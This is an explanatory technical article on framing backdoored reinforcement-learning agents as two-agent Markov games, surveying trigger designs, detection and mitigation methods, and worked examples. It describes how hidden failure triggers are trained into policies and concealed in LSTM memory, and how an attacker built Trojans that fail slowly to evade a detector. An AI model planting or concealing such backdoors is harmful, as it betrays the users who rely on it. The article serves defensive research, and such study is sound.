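# Modelling backdoored reinforcement-learning agents as two-agent Markov games

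## Backdoors in reinforcement learning and the idea of a Markov game

A Trojan agent is a reinforcement-learning agent with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody built into it. The agent plays a game, steers a robot or manages a radio network competently until it encounters a trigger, which is a particular input or sequence of events. Then it fails or does harm. The attacker normally keeps the trigger secret and ordinary testing seldom produces it, so a Trojan agent can seem normal.

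This can be modelled as a Markov game, in which two or more agents act in the same environment and their actions together determine what happens next. One player is the Trojan agent, and the other is an adversary whose actions can contain the trigger. The model turns the vague worry that something might trigger the backdoor into a definite problem of searching for adversary actions that make the Trojan agent do badly.

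### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward, which measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule that turns the description into an action, or into a set of probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, so the rule is encoded in many numerical weights that nobody can read the way they would read a program.

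The standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward function. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next.

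An agent in an MDP tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps ahead, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, set $\gamma$ to 0.9 for a small soccer game, so a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a goal now. This gives a player a reason to score soon. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues after the current move.

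The state is the true condition of the environment. In the Atari game Breakout, it includes the positions of the ball, the paddle and the remaining bricks. The observation is what the agent receives, which in Breakout is an image of the screen. Papers on backdoors often conflate the two. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a recent defence, describes the agent as observing "a state (or observation)". This does little harm in a clean game, but it can matter a good deal when there is a backdoor, because someone who alters a few pixels changes the observation without moving the ball or paddle.

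### Adding a second player

An MDP has only one decision-maker, so any other agent has to be modelled as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. In a Markov game, each agent has its own set of actions. The next state depends on the joint action, which is the pair of actions that the two agents take at the same time step. In the general form, each agent also has its own reward function.

Markov games are older than reinforcement learning. Lloyd Shapley introduced them as stochastic games in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille (2015), in an article also titled *Stochastic games*, describe Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman brought it to machine learning four decades later, at first thinking of it as an extension of the Markov decision process (MDP). In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman notes that MDPs came after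 Shapley's model, in 1957, and describes an MDP as a Markov game in which the second player has only one choice in every state.

Littman's 1994 paper dealt only with two players whose goals are directly opposed. One reward function is enough, since the agent tries to maximise it and the opponent tries to minimise it. Littman acknowledged that this simplification leaves the model unable to represent cooperation.

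A second player also changes what makes a policy good. Every MDP has at least one policy that no other policy beats from any starting state. In a Markov game, a policy's results depend on the opponent, as Littman's soccer experiment shows. Two players on a four-by-five grid each tried to carry the ball into a goal. Littman used Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, to train one policy against a random opponent, and it won 99.4 percent of its games against that kind of opponent. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The policy never scored against the challenger in about 5,500 games. Two other policies, which Littman had trained for the worst-case opponent, still won 35.0 and 37.5 percent of their games against challengers trained to beat them.

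The losing policy had no backdoor. It was weak because it played predictably, and every predictable attack in this soccer game has a perfect defence. Littman's procedure is close to that of a defender who holds a suspected Trojan agent's policy fixed and looks for the opponent that hurts it most. The policy that earns the most against a fixed opponent is called a best response. As the soccer result shows, an agent can have a devastating best response without having a backdoor, so finding one does not prove that the agent is a Trojan.

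### A grey square and a bent arm

Backdoor attacks came to reinforcement learning from image classification, where an attacker teaches a network to give a chosen label whenever an image contains a certain pattern. A reinforcement-learning agent makes a series of decisions, so an attacker has to spoil several of them rather than just one. Two experiments show how differently such attacks can work.

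The first, *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2020), trained agents to play five Atari games from screen images. The trigger was a grey square, three pixels by three, in the top left corner of the screen, which supposedly has no bearing on play. Without the square, the backdoored agents performed like normally trained ones. With it, those trained to take one particular action took it 99 to 100 percent of the time. The square had no such effect on agents without a backdoor, which rules out the explanation that it confuses any network. In Breakout, the researchers had to keep the square in view for about 20 successive states, roughly the time between two hits of the ball on the paddle, before the agent lost a life.

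In the second experiment, the trigger is something the opponent does, rather than an altered picture. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, used simulated robots that compete in pairs, including humanoids with 17 joints. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line behind a blocker. The opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still in the main experiments, and by bending its left arm or shifting to the left in others. The researchers preferred standing still because it looks less suspicious than a strange gesture but differs enough from normal play for the Trojan agent to recognise it.

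The Trojan humanoid won 49.9 percent of its games when its opponent behaved normally, against 49.5 percent for a humanoid without a backdoor. When the opponent showed the trigger, the Trojan humanoid won only 17.0 percent, so the trigger makes a loss much more likely but does not guarantee it. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same attack with a red and a blue humanoid. The blue one wins as long as the red one plays normally, but falls over immediately when the red one performs the trigger.

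The two attackers need different capabilities. The Atari attacker writes directly onto the image that the agent receives. In the humanoid game, each agent receives 380 numbers per step, computed from the physics of both bodies, and the opponent can influence those numbers only by moving. Wang and colleagues compare this to a driver who can change what another car's camera records by driving in front of it, but cannot make a landmark disappear.

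The grey square is a perturbation trigger, which the attacker adds directly to the observation and which usually takes effect in one step. The bent arm is a behavioural trigger, which consists of another agent's actions, typically over several steps, and which the Trojan agent perceives through the environment. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction, between perturbation-based and adversarial-agent attacks. Yu and colleagues instead classify triggers by duration, as instant or sequential.

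The two divisions agree on the square and the arm but differ on cases in between. Yu and colleagues count a pattern in one agent's successive observations as a sequential trigger, even though no opponent is involved. An attack on a traffic-congestion controller is also hard to classify. A malicious car sets off the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down, yet Chen and colleagues list this among the perturbation attacks, although a vehicle's movements produce the trigger. Wang and colleagues had treated it that way because, they argued, the controller does not interact with the vehicles as a competitor would, so the attack amounts to a limited way of manipulating its observation. How a trigger reaches the agent is thus separate from how long it lasts, even if the two are linked in the best-known examples.

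Yu and colleagues offer a compact definition for both kinds. Let $x$ be the agent's input, $\delta$ the trigger and $f_\delta(x)$ the same input with the trigger applied. A backdoored policy $\pi^{bd}$ then stays close to a clean policy $\pi^{cl}$ on ordinary inputs and close to the attacker's target behaviour $\pi^{tar}$ on triggered ones:

$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)).$$

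$f_\delta$ is easy to write down for the grey square, since it just overwrites nine pixels, but harder for the bent arm, where the changed input results from simulated physics that the Trojan agent's own movements also affect. A Markov game avoids this difficulty by treating the trigger as a series of moves by the second player and letting the transition rule determine what follows.

### What the defender has to work with

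Training an agent takes a lot of data and tuning, so people often get one from somebody else. Wang and colleagues describe a user who either outsources the training or downloads a finished policy. The user can inspect the program, so an attacker cannot just add a rule such as "if triggered, fail", but that kind of inspection would not reveal a backdoor in the weights of a neural network.

Often the user does not have the weights either, because the supplier provides only an interface that takes in observations and returns actions. Chen and colleagues assume this black-box setting. Their defender sees neither the agent's parameters nor its training data, but can run the agent in a simulator, try out different behaviours for the other player and record the resulting states, actions and rewards. Developers in robotics, industrial control and telecommunications increasingly have a simulator for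 ordinary safety testing, so requiring one is less demanding than it may sound. In one of their test cases, the agent controls a mobile network, assigning devices to base stations and setting transmission power. The adversary is a single device that sends carefully chosen signal measurements. The defender can test the controller by simulating devices that behave in many different ways.

Other defences assume somewhat more. Guo and colleagues can detect a backdoor without the agent's weights, but they need the weights to repair the agent by retraining it. The defender in *BehaviorGuard* lacks the resources to retrain the agent, but needs a record of clean behaviour for comparison.

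Whatever access the defender has, they do not initially know what the trigger looks like or how long it lasts. Guo and colleagues stress that this makes the problem much harder than its counterpart in image classification. A humanoid's action at each step consists of 17 numbers, so a candidate trigger of only ten steps consists of 170 numbers, each of which can vary continuously.

### One model for both kinds of trigger

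Wang and colleagues introduced the two-player model to this literature along with the attack. Citing Shapley, they defined the competitive game with a separate reward function for each player. In a 2023 conference paper, Guo and colleagues kept the two players and the two reward functions but used the model for detection: the defender takes the opponent's place and learns moves that reduce the Trojan agent's reward. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote the game with a single scalar reward, that of the Trojan agent, because they meant to track only its return. Both earlier papers had distinguished their subject from attacks that tamper with observations, but Chen and colleagues state that their formulation also captures one-step perturbation triggers against a single agent. In that case, the adversary's action is to choose whether and where a patch appears on the image.

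If they are right, a defender can use the same kind of search to look for the grey square and the bent arm. But these may not be the same kind of thing, because the arm is part of the game, while the square only changes a picture of the game. An attacker may also want something that the Trojan agent's reward does not measure. What does the two-agent model represent faithfully, and what does it leave out?

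## States, joint actions and transitions: setting up the game

Chen and colleagues define the game as a list of five items:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma), \qquad \mathcal{A} = \mathcal{A}^{\text{Trojan}} \times \mathcal{A}^{\text{adv}}.$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of joint actions, which contains every pair of one Trojan-agent action and one adversary action. $\mathcal{T}$ is the transition rule, $\mathcal{R}$ is the Trojan agent's reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An attack has to be described in these terms before a defender can search for it, which mostly means specifying $\mathcal{A}^{\text{adv}}$, the set of actions the attacker can take while the agent is running.

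Let $a$ be the Trojan agent's action and $b$ the adversary's. Then $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a, b)$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next when the players choose $a$ and $b$ in state $s$. $\mathcal{T}$ must give probabilities because the same joint action can have more than one outcome. In Littman's soccer game, both players choose a move and the program then carries them out in random order. If both players head for the same empty square, the one whose move comes first gets the square and the ball.

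Both players choose their actions at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Shapley's original games had this form, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. Turn-based games are a special case in which only one player has a choice in each state.

Chen and colleagues allow $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting. The return in an endless game could then be infinite, but they only add up rewards over a limited number of steps. Their definition of the game doesn't include a starting state. They specify one separately whenever they define a goal for the defender, and because the game is Markov, it can be any state. A defender can therefore look for triggers that work only in the middle of a game.

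### What each player can do

The model is easiest to apply to the robots. In Run to Goal, two robots face each other and each tries to reach the finish line on the far side. An action is a set of joint torques, which Guo and colleagues list as 8 numbers for a four-legged "ant" and 17 for a humanoid. Both players have the same kind of body and therefore the same action set, so a joint action of two humanoids has 34 numbers. A bent arm needs no special treatment because an opponent's torques can already produce it.

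In the simulated radio network, the controller and the adversary have no actions in common. The controller assigns base stations and sets power levels, while the adversary chooses the signal measurements that its one device sends. Several ordinary devices also use the network but are not players, so the transition rule has to account for their behaviour.

In the Atari games, the Trojan agent's actions are the moves of the game, and the adversary's are the possible patch placements. Chen and colleagues divide the screen into a seven-by-seven grid when they search for patches. With one patch position per cell, the adversary would have 50 actions, including the choice to show no patch. This set is much smaller than the humanoid's, but the Atari case fits the model less well because the agent has to see a patch before acting, whereas players in the Markov game choose simultaneously.

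### Earlier versions of the definition

The two-player model of attacks on trained agents predates its use for backdoors. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019) trained opponents to beat existing simulated robots that had no backdoor. They defined the game as $(S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu))$, where $\alpha$ is the adversary and $\nu$ the victim. Wang and colleagues used almost the same definition for their backdoor attack, but numbered the players 1 and 2. In both papers, the players share one set of states, each has its own reward function, and the discount factor appears only in the formula for the return.

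Wang and colleagues add that the game is symmetric if the two players have the same action set and the same reward function. Taken literally, this would make the game cooperative, because every joint action would give both players the same reward. They presumably meant that the rewards match once the players swap places.

Guo and colleagues also use two reward functions, but they split the state into two parts, $s_1$ and $s_2$, one for each player. This changes little mathematically, because the transition rule still takes both states and both actions as input, so one can treat the pair $(s_1, s_2)$ as a single state and recover the earlier definition. The split can be awkward for objects such as a football, which is not part of either player's body but must still be included in $s_1$ or $s_2$.

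The advantage of giving the victim and the attacker separate states is that the notation distinguishes perturbation triggers from behavioural triggers. This is clear from *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023), which studies attacks on agents without backdoors. An attacker who tampers with the input of a single agent adds a perturbation to the victim's own state, so the victim acts on $s^\nu + a^\alpha$. An attacker who controls an opponent can change only the opponent's state, and the victim acts on the pair $(s^\nu, s^\alpha)$. The single set $\mathcal{S}$ used by Chen and colleagues does not show this difference, which helps them treat both kinds of trigger alike.

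Their reward function is simpler as well. In the earlier definitions a reward can depend on the next state, while theirs depends only on the current state and the joint action. Nothing is lost if the aim is to maximise expected return, because one can replace the old reward by its average over the possible next states:

$$\mathcal{R}(s,a,b) = \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a,b)\, R(s,a,b,s').$$

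Leaving out the second player's reward is a bigger change, because the definition then describes how the adversary can affect the Trojan agent but not the adversary's goal.

### Fixing one player's policy

A Markov game becomes much simpler when one of the players follows a fixed policy. Suppose the Trojan agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, and suppose this never changes. If the adversary plays $b$ in state $s$, the chance of each next state is an average over what the Trojan agent might do, and so is the Trojan agent's expected reward:

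$$\mathcal{T}_\pi(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a, b), \qquad \mathcal{R}_\pi(s, b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{R}(s, a, b).$$

Both expressions now depend only on the state and the adversary's action, so the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which the Trojan agent is part of the environment. Similarly, if we fix the adversary's policy and average over $b$, the Trojan agent faces an ordinary MDP.

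Gleave and colleagues used this reduction for their attack, and Wang and colleagues used it again. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives the averaged transition rule in the form used here. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) applies the reduction to a game in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

The reduction has two conditions. The fixed policy may depend only on the current state, so a Trojan agent that remembers a trigger meets this condition only if the state includes its memory. The policy must also stay fixed while the other player learns. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally freeze a model after validating it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

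An adversary that faces a frozen agent is solving an MDP, and every MDP has an optimal deterministic policy, so the adversary has no need to randomize its actions. The averaged rule $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ depends on the Trojan agent's policy as well as the environment. Because that policy is a black box, even a defender with a perfect simulator of the environment has to learn $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ by playing against the agent.

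Learning to exploit a policy's weakness can take surprisingly little play. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries for 20 million time steps, compared with 680 million to 1.36 billion for the victims. In You Shall Not Pass, the trained blocker won 86 percent of its games without standing up, while a normal blocker won 47 percent. It lay on the ground in positions that made the runner behave badly. The runner had no backdoor but, like Littman's soccer policy, it had a severe weakness.

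### Detection and mitigation

Chen and colleagues use the reduction twice. For detection, they hold the Trojan agent's policy fixed and look for a sequence of $n$ adversary actions that makes its return as low as possible:

$$\max_{b_1, \dots, b_n} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\text{Trojan}}}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \gamma^{t-1}\bigl(-\mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t, b_t)\bigr)\right].$$

The minus sign turns the Trojan agent's losses into the adversary's gains. This is a best-response problem in which the adversary must choose its whole sequence of actions in advance. Guo and colleagues instead train a policy for the adversary, which can react to what happens. If neither the environment nor the Trojan agent behaves randomly, the two approaches can do equally well, because the adversary can predict everything that will happen. Otherwise, a policy that reacts can do better.

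For mitigation, Chen and colleagues hold the adversary's sequence fixed and look for the policy that earns the Trojan agent's side the most over a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, \mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right].$$

Here the adversary's action depends on the step number, not the state. Adding the step number to the state turns this into an ordinary MDP too. In practice, a defender does not know what a real adversary will do next, so the algorithm simulates the future with a default policy for the adversary. The agent's new action is therefore at most a best response to that default policy.

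Neither detection nor mitigation involves an equilibrium, which is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. Equilibria do exist in these games. Solan and Vieille credit Shapley with the proof for the original model, and Fink later extended it to games with several players whose goals are not strictly opposed. But the defender doesn't need an equilibrium for detection, because the aim is to find out how a particular agent behaves, and an equilibrium would describe how a different, better agent ought to behave. The omission matters more for mitigation, because nobody checks whether the adversary has a good reply to the repaired agent.

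### A game with two states

A toy example shows both problems. The game has two states, normal and triggered, and starts in normal. At each step the Trojan agent either advances, which earns +1, or falls, which earns −1. The adversary either waits or sends a signal. Waiting leaves the state unchanged, while a signal moves the game from normal to triggered permanently. The Trojan agent's policy is to advance in the normal state and fall in the triggered one. The discount factor is 0.9.

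If the adversary never signals, the Trojan agent's return is

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10.$$

If the adversary signals at the first step, the Trojan agent still earns +1 at that step, because it chooses its action while the state is normal. After that it falls at every step, and its return is

$$1 - (0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 1 - 9 = -8.$$

If the adversary waits one step before signalling, the return is $1 + 0.9 - 8.1 = -6.2$. In general, a signal at step $k$ gives the Trojan agent a return of $10 - 20 \times 0.9^k$. This is positive from the seventh step on, so a late trigger reduces the return much less than an early one.

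The detection problem is to find the adversary's best policy against this agent. In the triggered state, the adversary earns +1 for every fall, for a discounted total of 10. Signalling immediately is therefore worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$. Waiting once and then signalling is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 6.2$, so signalling immediately is the best response. A defender who looked only one step ahead would miss this policy, because the Trojan agent earns +1 at the first step whatever the adversary does.

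For mitigation, the defender takes the immediate signal as given and chooses the agent's actions. Advancing earns +1 in the triggered state too, so the best response is to override every fall, which restores the return to 10. If the agent falls once before the defender steps in, the return drops to 8.2, and after three falls it drops to about 5.1. The defender can restore the full return only because the signal affects nothing except the agent's choices. By contrast, a humanoid already on the ground may have lost the race whatever it does next.

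The averaging in the reduction matters when the fixed player acts at random. Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who has only partly hijacked another agent, and who controls it at each step with some probability $\epsilon$. Otherwise the hijacked agent behaves as usual. Suppose that in the toy game the attacker always tries to signal but gets control only one time in ten. The average transition rule then moves the game from normal to triggered with probability 0.1. A Trojan agent in the triggered state has a return of −10, so its return $V$ from the normal state satisfies

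$$V = 1 + 0.9\,\bigl(0.9\,V + 0.1 \times (-10)\bigr),$$

which gives $V \approx 0.53$. An attacker with 10 percent control thus destroys about 95 percent of the agent's return, because one successful signal is enough.

Liu and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, partial control can change the victim's return by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. They take this to mean that an attacker needs a lot of control to do serious damage. But for $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is $200\epsilon$ and the return cannot exceed 10, so the bound no longer limits the damage once $\epsilon$ reaches 5 percent. It also offers little protection against a trigger that only has to work once.

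### An adversary that adapts

In the toy game, always advancing earns 10 against any adversary, so a defender who finds the best response to one signal has found the best response to all of them. In most games, the best response depends on what the adversary does. Suppose the track has two lanes. At each step the agent picks a lane while the adversary blocks one, and the agent earns +1 if its lane is free and −1 if it is blocked. Against an adversary that always blocks the left lane, the best response is always to go right, which earns 10. If the adversary adapts and always blocks the right lane instead, the same policy earns −10.

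A minimax policy does as well as possible against the opponent that is worst for it. In the two-lane game, it picks each lane half the time, which earns 0 on average whatever the adversary does. The agent gives up the chance of 10 against a predictable adversary in return for protection against −10. For a general two-player game with opposed goals, Littman defines the value of a state as

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{b} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a,b),$$

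$$Q(s,a,b) = \mathcal{R}(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V(s').$$

$Q(s,a,b)$ is the immediate reward for a joint action plus the discounted value of what follows. The agent commits to probabilities for its actions, and we assume the opponent then picks the action that minimizes the agent's expected value.

Preparing for only one opponent is also dangerous outside toy games. Gleave and colleagues took the runner that had lost 86 percent of its games to the blocker on the ground and hid the blocker's position from it. The blinded runner won 99 percent of its games against that blocker, but its losses against a normal blocker rose from 47 to 78 percent. The researchers also retrained victims against a particular adversary, which protected them against that one. But when they ran the attack again, they found a new adversary that beat the retrained victim, this time by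 physically getting in its way.

Liu and colleagues propose to measure a policy by its exploitability, which is the negative of its return against the worst adversary. The defender looks for the policy with the lowest exploitability. They point out that an equilibrium would provide such a policy, but would also require the attacker's policy to be unexploitable, which the defender doesn't need. Their method trains both players but updates them at different speeds, and they prove that it converges to the most robust policy for the victim. In experiments with a simplified poker game and simulated sumo robots, it was more stable than the usual forms of adversarial training.

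For a Trojan agent, a minimax solution would help only with mitigation. The agent's policy is fixed during detection, so a best response to it is already the worst case. Replacing the Trojan policy with a minimax policy would leave the adversary no profitable new trigger to switch to. But it would require training a competent agent from scratch, which the user had hoped to avoid by getting one from somebody else.

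An attacker can also adapt before the game starts. Guo and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how their detector worked and built Trojan agents that failed more slowly to avoid detection. These agents evaded the detector in all four games, but the attack became much less effective and they took 14 to 59 percent longer to fail. The Markov game takes the Trojan policy as given, so solving for the adversary's best moves does not defend against an attacker who changes that policy.

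The order of moves also affects what a defender needs. In the two-lane game, an agent that could see which lane was blocked before choosing would take the other one and earn 10, without needing to play randomly. Littman notes that games with alternating turns always have a deterministic optimal policy. The mitigation algorithm of Chen and colleagues gives the defender this advantage by taking the adversary's current action as an input before choosing the agent's reply. This is easy to arrange in a simulator. In the robot games, however, an agent observes the positions of its opponent's joints but not the torques the opponent is about to apply, and Liu and colleagues point out that in many practical systems each agent's actions are private.

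## The Trojan policy and how the state remembers a trigger

A Trojan agent combines two policies. The benign policy, $\pi^{\text{win}}$, tries to win, and the failing policy, $\pi^{\text{fail}}$, tries to lose. Wang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues define the Trojan policy as the failing policy "if triggered" and the benign policy otherwise. Chen and colleagues turn this condition into a division of the state set $\mathcal{S}$ into two parts that do not overlap:

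$$\pi^{\text{Trojan}}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{S}^{\text{triggered}}, \\ \pi^{\text{win}}(s) & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{S}^{\text{normal}}. \end{cases}$$

They argue that the Trojan policy "remains Markovian" because the state already shows whether the trigger is active. This matters because a defender can treat a frozen Trojan agent as part of the environment only if the agent's behaviour depends on the current state alone.

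### What the state has to contain

In one game of Run to Goal, the opponent gives the trigger by standing still for 25 steps, then plays normally. In another, it never gives the trigger. If both games later reach exactly the same positions and velocities, the Trojan agent should fail in the first and play on in the second. A rule based only on positions and velocities cannot do both, so dividing up the physical states cannot produce the Trojan policy. The agents' observations don't help either, because they describe the bodies at one moment.

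The solution is to add a memory to the state. Let $x$ be the physical state and let the trigger be a sequence of $L$ adversary actions, $c_1, \dots, c_L$. A progress variable $m$ starts at 0 and changes with each adversary action $b$:

$$u(m,b) = \begin{cases} L, & m = L, \\ m+1, & m < L \text{ and } b = c_{m+1}, \\ 0, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Below $L$, this variable counts how much of the trigger the adversary has completed. At $L$, it acts as a flag that never resets. (The last line is slightly too simple. If the trigger is signal, signal, wait, then a third signal in a row should leave the progress at 2 rather than 0.) The transition rule for the enlarged state is

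$$\mathcal{T}^{+}(x', m' \mid x, m, a, b) = \mathcal{T}(x' \mid x, a, b)\,\mathbf{1}[m' = u(m,b)],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the progress variable has changed correctly and 0 if not. $\mathcal{S}^{\text{triggered}}$ now consists of all pairs $(x, m)$ with $m = L$, and the Trojan policy is Markovian.

A 25-step trigger multiplies the number of states by only 26. Some triggers need a more complicated memory. The trigger in *BLAST* (2025), an attack on teams of cooperating agents, combines a series of actions by the attacker's unit with that unit's position relative to the Trojan agent, so the progress rule must also depend on $x$. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines an enlarged state set of the same form, although its memory belongs to the attacker's trigger and the backdoored policy has none.

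The claim that the policy is Markovian is thus correct for the enlarged state, but any policy is Markovian once the state includes everything it depends on. Chen and colleagues also assume that the defender can observe the states. If those states included $m$, the defender could easily find the trigger by trying actions until $m$ went up, then repeating this for the next action. In practice the defender sees something like $x$, and cannot calculate $m$ without already knowing the trigger.

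Suppose the adversary in the toy game with a normal and a triggered state now has to signal three times in a row to trigger the agent. Before each of the three signals, the defender sees an agent that advances and earns +1. But the most the adversary can earn from that point on is 4.58 before the first signal, 6.2 before the second and 8 before the third. A search that treats these three situations as a single state cannot detect progress towards the trigger.

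A hidden memory also affects which adversaries can find the trigger. If the trigger is signal, wait, signal, a deterministic policy that reacts only to the visible state cannot produce it while that state stays the same, because it will keep repeating one action. A fixed list of actions can produce the trigger, since the position in the list serves as a counter. The rule that an adversary facing a frozen agent need not randomise holds only if the adversary sees the full state. The problem is milder in the robot games, where the bodies keep moving and an adversary can often infer from its own posture how much of the trigger it has completed.

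### How Wang and colleagues hid the flag

Wang and colleagues gave their Trojan agents this kind of memory in 2021. They started with a hard-coded teacher, a program that followed the piecewise policy by checking a true-or-false flag. Its opponent, also a program, started the trigger sequence with a certain probability at each step, used a counter to work through it, and then returned to normal play. The teacher could read the opponent's flag, so it didn't have to recognise the trigger.

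To keep the flag out of sight, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the teacher, using recordings that contained the observations and the teacher's actions but not the flag. The training minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_t \ell\bigl(\pi(s_i^{(t)}), a_i^{(t)}\bigr),$$

where $i$ numbers the games, $t$ numbers the steps and $\ell$ measures the distance between the network's action and the teacher's.

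Without the flag, the recordings seem contradictory, because the teacher may run in one game and fall in another from nearly the same position. A network that sees only the current observation can't match both actions. If $\ell$ is the squared difference, the network minimizes its loss by outputting the average of the two actions, weighted by how often each occurs, and this average may work for neither running nor falling. To imitate the teacher well, the network must infer from earlier observations whether the trigger has occurred, and remember it.

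Wang and colleagues therefore used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries numbers forward from step to step. Guo and colleagues also used an LSTM for their Trojan agents, with two layers of 128 units. Each unit carries forward two numbers, so the memory holds 512 numbers, more than the 380 in a humanoid's observation. For these agents, the policy is Markovian in the pair $(x, h)$, where $h$ is the network's memory. No part of $h$ is labelled as a flag, and there need not be a sharp boundary between its normal and triggered values.

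In the published pseudo-code, the opponent's flag returns to false when the trigger sequence ends. This is puzzling, because a teacher that checked the flag at every step would then go back to playing to win. Wang and colleagues want the victim to keep failing after the trigger has disappeared, so the teacher presumably keeps its own record that the trigger has occurred.

### Failing before the memory fades

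An LSTM can forget. In simplified form, one of its memory cells changes according to

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is new information, $i_t$ determines how much of it the cell takes in, and $f_t$, the forget gate, determines how much of the old value remains. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. If the forget gate stays at 0.99 and nothing new comes in, 58 percent of the original value is left after 54 steps, 33 percent after 110 and 11 percent after 223.

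Wang and colleagues say that an LSTM's memory is limited to hundreds of steps and gradually decays. They also wanted the trigger to be short so that nobody would notice it. The agent therefore has to lose before its memory of the trigger fades. Standing still would be the simplest way to lose, but it can be slow. In Run to Goal, for example, an ant that stands still may block its opponent's path.

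The researchers instead trained a fast-failing policy against a fixed opponent, by maximising

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl(c - \mathcal{R}_1(s^{(t)}, a_1^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)})\bigr), \qquad c < 0.$$

The minus sign makes the agent seek low rewards, and the constant penalty $c$ at each step encourages it to finish quickly. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, this policy took 53.56 steps on average to fail, compared with 109.87 for an agent that took no action. The gain was smaller in the other games, with steps falling by only 12 percent in You Shall Not Pass, from 71.68 to 62.96. The ants took 223.48 steps, compared with 265.79 for an ant that took no action, so the Trojan ants had to remember the trigger for much longer than the humanoids did.

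This may explain why short triggers worked poorly on the ants. Wang and colleagues played 1,000 games for each of several trigger lengths and recorded how often the victim won:

| Game | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 40.9% | 31.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% | 5.0% |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 11.2% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass (Humans) | 27.8% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
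| Sumo (Humans) | 15.9% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 8.7% |

The ant won 49.9 percent of its games without a trigger. Compared with that baseline, a five-step trigger did little harm, while a 100-step trigger did severe harm. A longer trigger gives the network more evidence that something unusual is happening. It also leaves less of the game in which the network must rely on memory alone. The experiment does not separate these two effects. In Sumo, trigger length made little difference beyond ten steps.

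The trained network doesn't behave like an exact counter either. Guo and colleagues used a default trigger length of 25 steps, but report that a 40-step sequence was the most effective at triggering the ants. An exact counter would have triggered the agent at step 25, and further trigger actions would have had no effect.

### Finding the flag inside a network

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) had already found something like a flag in an LSTM two years before Wang and colleagues' attack. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, they trained an agent to cross a grid with holes in it while seeing only the three-by-three area around itself. The agent normally went to the user's destination in the top right corner. If a coloured patch appeared for a single step, it went to the attacker's destination in the top left corner instead, even though the patch had gone. They described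 this as a partially observable Markov decision process, an MDP in which the agent does not see the whole state, and made the hidden part of the state include whether the trigger had appeared.

The researchers then recorded the network's memory in 350 runs with the trigger and 350 without. Some cells reacted briefly to the patch and returned to normal, and some did not react at all. A third group stayed at unusual values long afterwards, but only in the backdoored agent. When the researchers changed these values by hand, the agent switched destination but could still avoid the holes. This is good evidence that the flag was stored in the network rather than the environment, and that a few cells were enough to store it.

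The flag could also change by accident. On an empty 23-by-23 grid with no trigger, the agent went to the attacker's destination in all 1,000 trials. The trials were identical, so they count as one failure. The recordings show that one of the lasting cells jumped at around step 24. In another case, a lasting cell dropped suddenly at step 20 and a triggered agent went back to normal. Most of these accidents happened on grids very different from those used in training.

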